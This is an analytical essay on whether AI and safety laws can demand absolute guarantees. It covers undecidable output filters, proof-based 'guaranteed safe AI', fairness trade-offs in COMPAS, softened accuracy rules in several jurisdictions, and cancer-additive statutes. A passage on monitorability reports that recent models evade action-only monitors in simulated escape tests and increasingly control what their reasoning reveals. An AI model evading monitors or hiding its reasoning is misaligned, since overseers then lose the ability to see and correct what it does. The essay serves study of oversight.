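Suppose, with invented figures, that one use in 100,000 is an attack, one attack in 1,000 gets a forbidden output past the filter, and each success costs at least £10 million. The expected loss is at least 10 pence per use. At 100 million uses a day, one attack succeeds each day on average, even though the filter handles almost all requests correctly.

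Exact enforcement is possible when the rule names actions instead of meanings. Suppose an agent must never transfer money from a company's account. A monitor that detects every action the agent attempts, and can stop it before it happens, can block every transfer and allow everything else without predicting what the agent's program will do. This fails if the agent can act outside the monitor's view, or if the harm lies in the text itself. A monitor can detect that an agent is about to send a message, but deciding whether the message contains a dangerous idea brings back the original problem.

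The theorem applies to people only in a limited way. Amer and colleagues show that no perfect filter exists for messages that cause harm through a recipient who follows every instruction exactly and has unlimited time and memory. No person is like that, so they warn against treating the result as a theorem about persuasion.

They also object to treating an excessively cautious filter as automatically safe. A filter that blocked all detailed discussion of a virus might stop a terrorist, but it might also stop a researcher who was close to a treatment. They do not show that any existing filter has done this, but the objection is a reasonable challenge to anyone who counts the harm from an answer and ignores the harm from a refusal.

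They advise lawmakers to stop writing rules that a system must "never" produce an output defined by its meaning or effect. The law should instead state a tolerated error rate for a described pattern of use and a described adversary, and say who reviews the mistakes. For example, it might allow no more than one dangerous answer in a million ordinary requests, and separately require the safeguards to hold against five specialists working for a month. The developer would then know what to test, although statistical testing would still limit how low a rate it could demonstrate.

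This is sensible advice for harms that society can absorb and correct. It does not address the concern of people who want to wait, because they think one irreversible disaster is too many and would reject any rate that made one likely over a model's lifetime. The proof cannot settle that disagreement. Amer and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a deployment is safe enough, or whether the law should prohibit it, requires other evidence.

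### Proofs for particular systems

No algorithm can judge every program, but engineers can prove things about a particular program written with proof in mind. In 2009 an Australian team did so for seL4, the central part of an operating system. They proved that roughly 8,700 lines of code did what their specification required, which took about 20 person-years. The team assumed that the hardware worked correctly. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a flaw in common processors that could leak secrets through the side effects of running ordinary code, even if the program's logic had been proved correct.

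In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed extending this approach to advanced AI. Their proposal depends on proofs usually being far easier to check than to find. An untrusted AI system could write a program together with a proof that the program obeys certain rules. A small, simple checker would then verify the proof, and people would run the program only if it passed. They also wanted hardware that would not run anything without a valid proof.

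The theorem does not rule this out, because the checker need not recognise every safe program. It accepts only programs that come with a valid proof, so it blocks every forbidden program, along with many that would have done no harm.

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro, Bengio and others set out a broader framework called "guaranteed safe AI". It combines a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate that the system meets the specification within that model. The certificate may be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that none will occur. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed a £59 million programme under Dalrymple to develop the idea.

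AI systems have since become much better at finding proofs, so that part of the plan looks more realistic than it did in 2023. Modelling the world accurately is harder. Engineers understand electricity well enough to state what a power-grid controller must never do, and perhaps to prove that it won't. But to prove that a new protein will harm nobody, they would need an accurate mathematical model of the human body. If the model is poor, a regulator may learn little about the danger even from a mathematically flawless proof. Amer and colleagues make a similar point about software, where people must still establish what a verification covers even when the code is written automatically.

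A legislature could use this research now for narrow components, for example by requiring proof that the software controlling access to a model's files follows its specification. It could not reasonably treat that as proof that the whole model was safe.

### Watching what nobody can prove

A developer that cannot prove how a model will behave can monitor it and intervene when something goes wrong. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute defines a system's "monitorability" as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

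Developers commonly use one AI model to review another's actions and its visible reasoning, the text in which it works through a task. In tests before release, the institute found that several properties that make this review possible were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some were weakening faster than the team had expected.

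AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated environments, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

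The escapes are consistent with the theorem's positive result about actions, because an exact monitor needs a complete list of forbidden actions and the power to stop each one. An agent can often do harm through steps that look ordinary individually, such as copying a file, opening a connection and running a script. A monitor then has to judge the combined effect of the steps, and seeing the model's reasoning helps it do so. A block on all outside connections does not depend on what the model writes about its plans, but it also prevents much useful work.

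The findings strengthen one argument for waiting. A common alternative is to release models gradually, monitor them closely and correct problems early, but this becomes riskier if each new generation is harder to monitor. The evidence does not show that monitoring has stopped working, and researchers may find better techniques. But a regulator that approves a model because its developer will monitor it should ask for evidence that monitoring works on that model, since a monitor that worked on the previous one may miss more on the next.

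### Which guarantees a law can ask for

Some guarantees are impossible. No developer can build a perfect filter for an undecidable rule if its model can output any text. No one can prove that a system is free of dangers nobody has thought of, because a proof covers only the properties and assumptions that somebody has written down. Some definitions of fairness conflict, so a developer usually cannot satisfy all of them at once. A statute that requires one of these guarantees before release is in effect a permanent ban.

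Other guarantees are merely unavailable today. Nobody can currently show that a particular frontier model, with its limited output length, will never give useful help to someone building a weapon, though no theorem rules out such a demonstration. It cannot be done yet because nobody has defined "useful help" precisely enough and researchers do not understand the models well enough to predict everything they might do. The UK institute says that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that their systems will always behave as intended. A law that required this kind of guarantee before release would pause releases for an unknown length of time, and its supporters could reasonably ask the government to fund research that might end the pause.

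A third sort of guarantee already exists, but it is narrow. A developer can guarantee that a filter blocks every phrase on a list, that a small program meets its specification, or that an agent cannot make payments through a channel that a monitor fully controls. A legislature can make such guarantees absolute duties without requiring the impossible, as Congress could for the height of a drawbar.

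For everything else, somebody must decide on incomplete evidence whether to allow a release. People who want to wait have a good argument that the developer should bear the burden of that uncertainty when a mistake could be irreversible. But "until proved safe" is poor wording for their rule because it does not specify which property must be proved, what assumptions the proof may use or which official decides whether the proof is good enough. A judge would have to either treat those words as a permanent ban or allow releases under a standard the legislature never set.

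## Duties to be unbiased or accurate

If a law bans AI systems until somebody proves them safe, researchers might one day learn enough to end the ban. More research may not help if the law instead requires proof that the systems are unbiased, because "unbiased" has several reasonable definitions and a system usually can't satisfy them all. A legislature that demands an unbiased system without choosing a definition may therefore have imposed requirements that contradict each other.

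### Two correct answers about one program

The COMPAS program estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica studied its scores in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that it was biased against black defendants, because among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

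Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the records of 6,150 of these defendants and found that both claims were correct. She also showed that no program could have satisfied both sides, using a formula that connects four quantities. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of high-risk ratings that turn out to be right. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders the program misses, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly rates as high risk. For any group,

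FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. The first term is the number of reoffenders per non-reoffender. Multiplying it by the last term, the share of reoffenders the program catches, gives the number of right ratings per non-reoffender. Multiplying that by the middle term, the number of wrong ratings for each right one, gives the number of wrong ratings per non-reoffender.

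Suppose that groups A and B each contain 4,000 people, and that half of A but only a fifth of B will reoffend. In both groups the program catches 75 per cent of reoffenders, and 80 per cent of its high-risk ratings are right. In group A it flags 1,500 of the 2,000 reoffenders and 375 of the 2,000 others, a false positive rate of 18.75 per cent. In group B it flags 600 of the 800 reoffenders and 150 of the 3,200 others, a false positive rate of about 4.7 per cent. Someone who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be rated high-risk in group A as in group B, even though high-risk ratings are right equally often in both groups.

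The designer can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. If she raises group B's rate to 18.75 per cent, the program flags 600 people in that group wrongly and 600 correctly, so only half of those it rates high-risk reoffend. If she lowers group A's rate to 4.7 per cent and keeps its high-risk ratings 80 per cent reliable, the program identifies fewer than a fifth of group A's reoffenders.

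In the Broward data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If the program had been equally reliable for both groups and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, its false positive rate under the formula would still have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions. First, scores should be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30 per cent of the people in the group who score 30 per cent reoffend. Second, reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups. Third, non-reoffenders should also have the same average score in both groups.

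A few lines of algebra show why the conditions conflict. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let *x* be the average score of reoffenders and *y* the average score of everyone else. Then, in each group,

*p* = *p*·*x* + (1 − *p*)·*y*

which is the same as *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*. If the groups have different base rates but share the same *x* and *y*, the equation can hold for both only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. The program must then give every reoffender a score of 100 per cent and everyone else zero. So the three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Coming close to meeting all three requires coming close to one of those special cases. The result applies equally to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

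The theorem does not excuse every kind of discrimination, since an employer can always obey a rule against rejecting applicants because of their race. The theorem also takes the recorded outcomes as given. Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending as future arrest. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the base rates may be biased, and a program that fits them perfectly will repeat the bias.

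Legislators can avoid the conflict by choosing which errors matter most for a particular use. Chouldechova considers a policy of penalizing everyone rated high risk more harshly. If the penalty in the example above were 30 extra days in jail, people who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 5.6 extra days in group A and 1.4 in group B, which is a strong reason to limit false positives. If a high-risk rating led to help with housing or addiction instead, a missed case might matter more. Statisticians can measure the effects of each choice, but Chouldechova says fairness is a social and ethical concept.

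### A duty to find out

In 2017 and 2018 South Wales Police tested live facial recognition in public places. The system checked faces from a camera against a watchlist, alerted officers to a possible match and automatically deleted the other faces, according to the Court of Appeal in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). Edward Bridges challenged its use, partly under the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

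The claimant had no evidence that the police software was biased, and a lower court had counted that against him. The Court of Appeal thought this "put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to stop public bodies overlooking what they ought to know. The judges accepted that the duty "does not require the impossible", but it does require reasonable steps to find out how a policy may affect people of different races and sexes. The police had never checked whether the software had an unacceptable bias.

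The police relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were wrong. About 98 per cent of both the right and the wrong alerts concerned people he classed as white north European, and he saw no sign of bias. But his figures could show only how often an alert was wrong. To work out a false positive rate, he also needed to know how many people of each race had walked past the cameras, and the system had deleted their faces. About three of the wrong alerts concerned people outside his white north European category. If 3,000 such people had passed, their false positive rate would be one in 1,000, but if only 300 had passed, it would be one in 100.

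The police could not recover the missing data because it had been deleted to protect people's privacy. The judges accepted this but still required them to test the software another way. The police also pointed out that two people, including an officer, had to agree before anyone acted on an alert. The judges replied that people also misidentify faces, and that the police could not learn anything about the software from this safeguard.

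The manufacturer said that its training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but it would not release the details. An expert witness thought these assurances were not enough. The judges understood why the company wanted secrecy, but held that this did not relieve the police of their own duty. They hoped that forces using the technology in future would satisfy themselves that "everything reasonable which could be done had been done" to avoid bias.

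*Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) presents the case as a decision about who must test a government algorithm and prove whether it discriminates. The judges gave a clear answer on testing, which a police force can follow by commissioning an independent trial or refusing to buy software it isn't allowed to examine. They did not say how large a difference between groups would be unacceptable, or which error rate to compare. A force that tested carefully, found a large gap and used the software anyway might have met this part of the duty, though it could still face a claim for discrimination.

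### Accuracy in Brussels and Beijing

Accuracy is less contested than fairness, but lawmakers who demanded it outright also backed down. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act governs the data developers use to build high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The European Commission's original proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), required these data to be relevant, representative, and "free of errors and complete", which no developer could promise about ten million employment records.

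The final version, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, requires the data to be "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. Developers must also look for biases that could harm people's rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

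The new words are still demanding, and closer to Asquith's "physically possible" than to "reasonably practicable". They make no allowance for cost, so a strict judge could require a developer to correct every error it could find. The reference to the intended purpose is probably the more useful limit, because a developer need not correct details that don't affect how the system works.

The separate duty to look for bias is necessary because accurate data can still produce discrimination. If a firm hired almost no women for 20 years, software that learns from its records may rank women lower even if the records contain no errors.

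In three months, China's rules for generative AI went from demanding a guaranteed result to imposing a duty of effort. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for services that generate text, images and other content for the public. In DigiChina's translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), generated content "shall be true and accurate", and providers would have had to be able to ensure the accuracy of their training data. If a model produced forbidden content, the provider would have had three months to prevent a repeat through retraining or similar methods.

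Sun and Zeng report in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that Chinese companies and lawyers doubted whether anyone could ensure the authenticity of data from the open internet. They add that a business using an open-source model might find some of the duties impossible to meet, since it often cannot learn what data the model was trained on.

The regulator and six other government bodies issued the final rules that July, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). In AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the rules require providers to "employ effective measures" to increase the accuracy and reliability of what their services generate. The final rules also changed the training-data duty in the same way and dropped the three-month deadline.

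The final rules soften the duty of accuracy but still prohibit content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, with no exception for a provider that took effective measures to prevent it. A provider cannot guarantee that a model will never produce such content, just as it cannot guarantee that everything the model produces is true. The government's priorities therefore explain the difference better than technical limits do.

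"Effective measures" is vague, but a national standard that took effect in November 2025 makes part of the duty measurable. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance company, reports that a service must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of 1,000 test questions and refuse at least 95 per cent of 300 questions that it ought to refuse. Such a test measures whether answers are acceptable to the authorities, not whether they are true. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators can make it binding in practice by relying on it. *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation by the American research centre CSET, notes that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

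### "Unbiased" AI for the American government

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), told federal agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The models "shall be truthful" when users ask for facts or analysis, and shall be neutral tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

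The order raises a different problem of definition from the one in the COMPAS dispute. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, which was plainly inaccurate. But it also lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" among the faults it opposes. Suppose a user asks for pictures of surgeons, and a developer adjusts its model to show as many women as men. The developer may think this removes a bias in the training data, while an official applying the order may think it adds one. They could not resolve that disagreement from the word "unbiased" alone.

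Nobody can guarantee that a language model will always be truthful, and the order made some allowance for this. It directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, to take account of technical limitations. It also directed OMB to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions.

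OMB followed in December with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). New contracts for language models must require compliance with the two principles. At a minimum, agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as comparisons of a model's answers to matching questions about opposing political views.

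So a vendor can supply everything on the minimum list without testing whether its model is neutral. The title of a law firm alert, Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), sums up the change well. The terms still have some force, because agencies should make compliance a condition of payment and can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then pays for removing the model. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB's director extends it.

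### Colorado drops its duty of care

Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers of high-risk AI, and the businesses that used it, to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It did not require the systems to be unbiased. California's legislators also chose a reasonable care standard for the final version of SB 1047.

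The duty never took effect. After xAI challenged the law, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, about two months before it was due to start (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

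Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* contains no duty of care against discrimination. Developers must tell their business customers about a system's intended uses, the kinds of data used to train it and its known limitations. A business must tell people when a system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the system's role within 30 days. It must also let the person correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

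Under the replacement, existing discrimination law still applies, and using an automated system is no defence to a claim. If a court finds unlawful discrimination, it divides responsibility between the developer and the business according to their relative fault. Neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discriminatory conduct to the other. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to check their AI contracts for such terms immediately.

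The law does not require anyone to test for discrimination. A developer has to disclose the limitations it knows about, so one that never compares error rates between groups has less to disclose. The judges in *Bridges* refused to let the police benefit from that kind of ignorance. A duty of reasonable care might have had a similar effect in Colorado, because a careful developer would probably test for discrimination.

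The state's attorney general proposed detailed rules in October. He said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise would not bind the attorney general and that businesses needed at least 12 months to prepare. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

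### Whether softer words excuse discrimination

| Law | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, training data | "free of errors and complete" | "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" |
| China, generated content | "shall be true and accurate" | "employ effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
| US federal purchasing | Models "shall be truthful" and neutral | The order stands, but vendors can meet the minimum with four kinds of information |
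| Colorado | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Documents, notices, correction of data and human review |

Someone who has lost a job or a loan because of biased software may see these changes as excuses, since a company that only has to make an effort can say it tried, even though she is no better off. The usual reply is that a duty to test the software against a named measure helps her more than an undefined guarantee, because she can enforce it.

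COMPAS supports the reply, because if Florida law had simply required the program to be "unbiased", Northpointe could have pointed to the reliability of its ratings and ProPublica to the false positives, and a judge would have had to choose between them without guidance. A law could instead require the company to publish each group's false positive rate every year, and prohibit any group's rate from being more than one and a half times another's. The program in the earlier example, with rates of 18.75 and 4.7 per cent, would clearly fail that test.

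Specifying a measure can also do harm. The company in the example could comply by wrongly flagging 450 more people in group B, which would equalize the two rates without helping anyone in group A. A careful drafter would therefore limit the false positive rate in every group as well as the gap between groups. The drafter would also have to check that all the limits can be met together, since the formula shows that strict limits on several error rates may conflict.

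Softening a duty to prevent bias doesn't make discrimination lawful, because existing discrimination law still applies. Colorado's replacement law says so expressly. But a rejected applicant sees only her own result, and to show that software treats her group worse, she usually needs figures for thousands of people. If the law hasn't required the company to collect those figures, she may be unable to prove that anyone violated her rights.

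The reply is therefore right about how to write a law, but it is a poor defence of most of these changes. None of the four later texts limits the difference in error rates between groups. The EU at least requires developers to look for bias and reduce it. China's standard sets pass marks for acceptable answers instead. OMB made bias test results optional, and Colorado gave up reasonable care, a workable standard that had never required the impossible. Its legislators could have kept that standard and added a duty to test, which would have given businesses more certainty about what to do and rejected applicants better evidence.

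## Do absolute duties make people safer?

The dispute about absolute duties is partly factual, as is the narrower question of whether a rejected applicant gains more from a precise duty to test than from a promise of perfect fairness. People who want judges to enforce absolute duties as written expect such duties to keep dangerous products off the market and push firms to invent safer ones. Those who want to limit them expect officials to avoid using such strict rules, and firms to replace banned products with worse ones. Two American statutes about cancer provide the best evidence, because Congress kept each in force for at least twenty years.

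### The Delaney clause

In the 1950s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Congressman James Delaney said the decision had opened a door that Congress should have "slammed shut and locked", as the Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992) recounts. Under the Delaney Clause, which became law in 1958, no food additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. Congress applied the same rule to colourings in 1960.

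At the time, nobody knew how to identify a safe dose of a carcinogen. The health secretary, Arthur Flemming, told Congress that officials therefore had no basis for setting one, and promised to ask for the power to do so if the science improved. The FDA could judge whether a substance caused cancer in a proper test, but if it found that the substance did, it had to refuse approval.

Scientific advances soon made the clause harder to apply. According to an industry count, the number of known human carcinogens rose from four in 1958 to 37 in 1978, by which time more than 500 substances had caused cancer in animals. In *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, Merrill (1988) adds that chemists had learned to detect much smaller traces, which brought more substances under the clause. Researchers had also found that ordinary food contains many natural substances that may cause cancer in laboratory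 animals. Merrill, a former chief counsel to the FDA, thought these developments gave officials "irresistible incentives" to reinterpret the clause or ignore it.

Congress made the best-known exception itself. Americans had used the sweetener saccharin since the early 1900s, and diabetics relied on it. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning it because it caused bladder tumours in rats. The public objected, and within months Congress left the absolute rule in place but barred the FDA from banning saccharin and required a warning label instead. Congress renewed the exemption repeatedly, then dropped the label requirement in 2000, after scientists concluded that the tumours arose in a way that did not apply to people.

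The FDA made smaller exceptions of its own. It approved a green dye that contained a carcinogenic impurity, reasoning that the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests, and an appeals court agreed in 1984. It also declined to ban a solvent used to decaffeinate coffee, although it accepted that the solvent caused cancer in animals. Cooper explains in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* that each step made officials more confident that they could estimate small risks numerically.

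### One in 19 billion

In 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, after finding that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists estimated that a user's lifetime cancer risk was at most one in 19 billion from the orange dye and one in nine million from the red. The FDA claimed an inherent power to ignore trivial risks, which it defined as those below one in a million. A person runs about a one-in-a-million risk by eating one peanut every 250 days, if each contains the permitted amount of a natural mould toxin.

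In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial but held, "with some reluctance", that the clause made no exception for them. The court would normally have assumed that Congress allowed one, but the same law told the FDA to weigh several factors for every other hazard, and a committee had rejected a proposal to let scientists approve minute amounts of a carcinogen. The court could see why Congress had been so rigid, since cancer frightened people and legislators thought the colour of a lipstick hardly mattered.

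If all 240 million Americans of the time had faced the estimated risks, the orange dye would have had about a one in 80 chance of causing a single case of cancer in their lifetimes, so banning it protected practically nobody. The red dye would have caused about 27 cases. That is very few over some 70 years, but defenders of the clause have a reasonable argument here, because manufacturers could use another colour.

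The ban might even have done harm. The judges pointed out that a company that could not use a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of one in 20 million might switch to a dye that was poisonous in some other way, with a risk of one in 10 million. The FDA could approve the second dye because the clause covered only cancer. An absolute rule can increase risk in this way, but the judges gave no example of a company making such a switch.

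### Pesticides and the 1996 replacement

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets limits on pesticides in food, had a similar problem. The law let farmers use carcinogenic pesticides on raw crops within those limits. The clause applied only if processing concentrated the residue above the raw crop's limit, as can happen when grapes are dried into raisins. The law could therefore ban a weak carcinogen that became concentrated and allow a stronger one that did not.

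In 1988 the EPA decided to keep allowing four pesticides that it had classed as carcinogens, because it thought the risk was negligible. In *Les v. Reilly*, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the EPA could not do this and that only Congress could change the scheme. The Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reported in 1993 that the Supreme Court had let the decision stand. Even then, the EPA moved slowly. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the EPA had proposed to withdraw its approvals for the processed foods but had not withdrawn the matching limits for raw crops, although its own policy required it to.

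Osteen argues in *Pesticide Regulation Issues* that a rule based only on one product's risk can increase the danger to health or the environment, because it prevents officials from comparing that product with the alternatives.

In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and required "reasonable certainty" that they would do no harm. For carcinogens, regulators have generally taken this to mean a lifetime cancer risk of at most about one in a million. The new standard was looser for some processed foods, but it also covered raw crops, where the old law had let officials weigh a pesticide's benefits to farmers, and it normally required an extra safety margin for children. This is good evidence that a qualified duty can protect people more widely than an absolute one, although legislators could have extended the absolute duty to raw crops if they had been willing to ban the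 pesticides.

### The red dye

The clause still applies to other additives and to colourings. In 1990 the FDA banned Red No. 3 in cosmetics because it had caused thyroid tumours in rats, but left the dye's separate approval for food in place for another 35 years.

In 2022 campaigners asked the FDA to apply the clause to food, and in January 2025 it agreed. The FDA said in its order that the dye meets the general safety standard of "a reasonable certainty of no harm", but that the law requires the agency to withdraw it (Federal Register, 2025). High doses appear to cause tumours in male rats by raising a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and rodents are much more sensitive to this than people. Researchers did not find the tumours in female rats, or in mice, gerbils or dogs.

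The FDA estimated the highest human intake at 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The dose it treated as having no harmful effect on the rats' thyroid hormones was 35.8 milligrams, about 143 times as high, although the order gives the margin as 210.

The FDA (2025) told the public that claims of a risk to people "are not supported by the available scientific information". It later rejected a company's objection, according to The Daily Intake's *FDA Denies Request for Public Hearing on Repeal of Authorizations*. Manufacturers must stop using the dye in food by 15 January 2027 and in swallowed medicines by 18 January 2028.

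Regulators have rarely said so plainly that an absolute duty forced them to ban something they considered safe. The FDA's assessment could be wrong, and a rigid rule does protect people against regulators who are too easily reassured. But the history is also a problem for defenders of absolute duties. If the dye had been dangerous, people would have eaten it for decades despite the clause, because nobody had made the FDA apply it as written.

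We can't tell from the court cases how many carcinogenic additives companies abandoned because they knew the FDA would have to refuse them. That benefit may be real, but the clause probably accounts for only part of it, because companies had to show that food additives were safe anyway. Merrill reports that officials in 1958 said the law would mean the same with or without the clause. The clause probably mattered most for weak carcinogens, which a regulator using its judgment might have approved.

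### An ample margin of safety

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act, passed in 1970, covered hazardous pollutants from sources such as factories. The EPA had to list them and limit each one to a level that provided "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". Once it listed a pollutant, it had 180 days to propose a limit and another 180 to make it final.

Read literally, the duty seemed to require zero emissions of any carcinogen with no known safe dose, which could close an entire industry. The EPA set standards for only seven substances in two decades (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992, *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*). In the mid-1980s it was studying 37 priority pollutants, and estimates of the cancers associated with them ranged from several hundred to several thousand a year.

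Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, was one of the seven. In 1975 the EPA rejected a complete ban and proposed limiting emissions to the lowest level the best available equipment could achieve, provided that the cost of closing the industry would be "grossly disproportionate" to the remaining risk. The phrase is close to Asquith's test for British mine owners, but Congress had not put it in the statute.

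The EPA estimated that unregulated emissions caused up to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living near the plants, and that its 1976 standard would cut emissions by 95 per cent. On those figures, the standard would prevent up to 19 cases a year. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning group, sued because the standard ignored the "ample margin". To settle the case, the EPA proposed in 1977 to halve the main emission limit and adopt an eventual goal of zero emissions. It took no final action for more than seven years, then withdrew the proposal in 1985.

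The EPA's estimates imply that the stricter limit would have prevented at most one cancer every two years, even if it had halved all the remaining emissions. The 1976 compromise had already removed most of the danger. This supports the case for limiting absolute duties, though the estimates were rough and covered only cancers near the plants.

Another environmental group challenged the withdrawal in the D.C. Circuit. In *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), the group argued that without a known safe level the limit had to be zero. The EPA argued that it could set the limit at whatever level the best equipment achieved. Its lawyer accepted that if a pollutant caused harm at 100 parts per million, the EPA could set the limit at 99, if that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost far too much.

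The judges rejected both arguments and divided the decision into two steps. The EPA must first decide what level is safe, considering only health. As in *Benzene*, a safe level can carry some risk, so experts must judge which risks are acceptable "in the world in which we live". If no level above zero is acceptable, the limit must be zero, whatever the cost. The EPA then adds the ample margin to allow for what scientists do not know. At this step it may consider cost and technology when deciding how much further to cut emissions.

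In 1989, the EPA used this reading to set numerical risk levels for benzene. It presumed that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 was acceptable for the most exposed person, then tried to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million. The agency had taken almost twenty years to turn the statute into a workable rule.

### Did strictness cause the delay?

In *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* (1985), Graham blamed the design of section 112. He thought officials were reasonably well-intentioned but responded badly to impossible instructions. Listing a pollutant set a deadline for issuing a very strict rule, so officials put off listing and demanded ever more scientific evidence first, even for substances that clearly caused cancer. Graham wanted Congress to relax the deadlines and let the EPA weigh costs against benefits.

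John Dwyer, an American law professor, gave a political explanation in *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990). Legislators win credit for promising air that harms nobody, and leave regulators and judges to decide how much risk is acceptable. Regulators will not carry out the literal command, so they delay or look for another reading. The promise also makes reform difficult, because any legislator who proposes a realistic limit appears to be trading lives for money. Giovinazzo summarises the complaint as being that such laws set a lofty goal without explaining how to reach it.

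Dwyer's account fits the vinyl chloride story well. But the statute's lofty wording also gave the environmental groups a basis for suing the EPA, and it meant the agency had to justify its limits by their effect on health.

In *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation* (1988), the public policy scholar John Mendeloff reached a similar conclusion about workplace chemicals, arguing that overregulation of a few substances caused underregulation of the rest. When OSHA, the American workplace regulator, proposed a very strict limit, employers fought it for years because they had a lot to lose. OSHA had the staff for only a few such fights, so most dangerous chemicals kept old limits or had none. Mendeloff favoured milder limits on many more substances.

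Suppose each of 100 chemicals kills 20 workers a year (the figures here are invented). If OSHA can finish five strict rules that each prevent 95 per cent of the deaths from one chemical, it saves 95 lives a year. If it can finish 25 milder rules that each prevent 70 per cent, it saves 350. This argument depends on milder rules being quicker to make. If OSHA could finish only five or six of them, it would save fewer lives than with the five strict rules.

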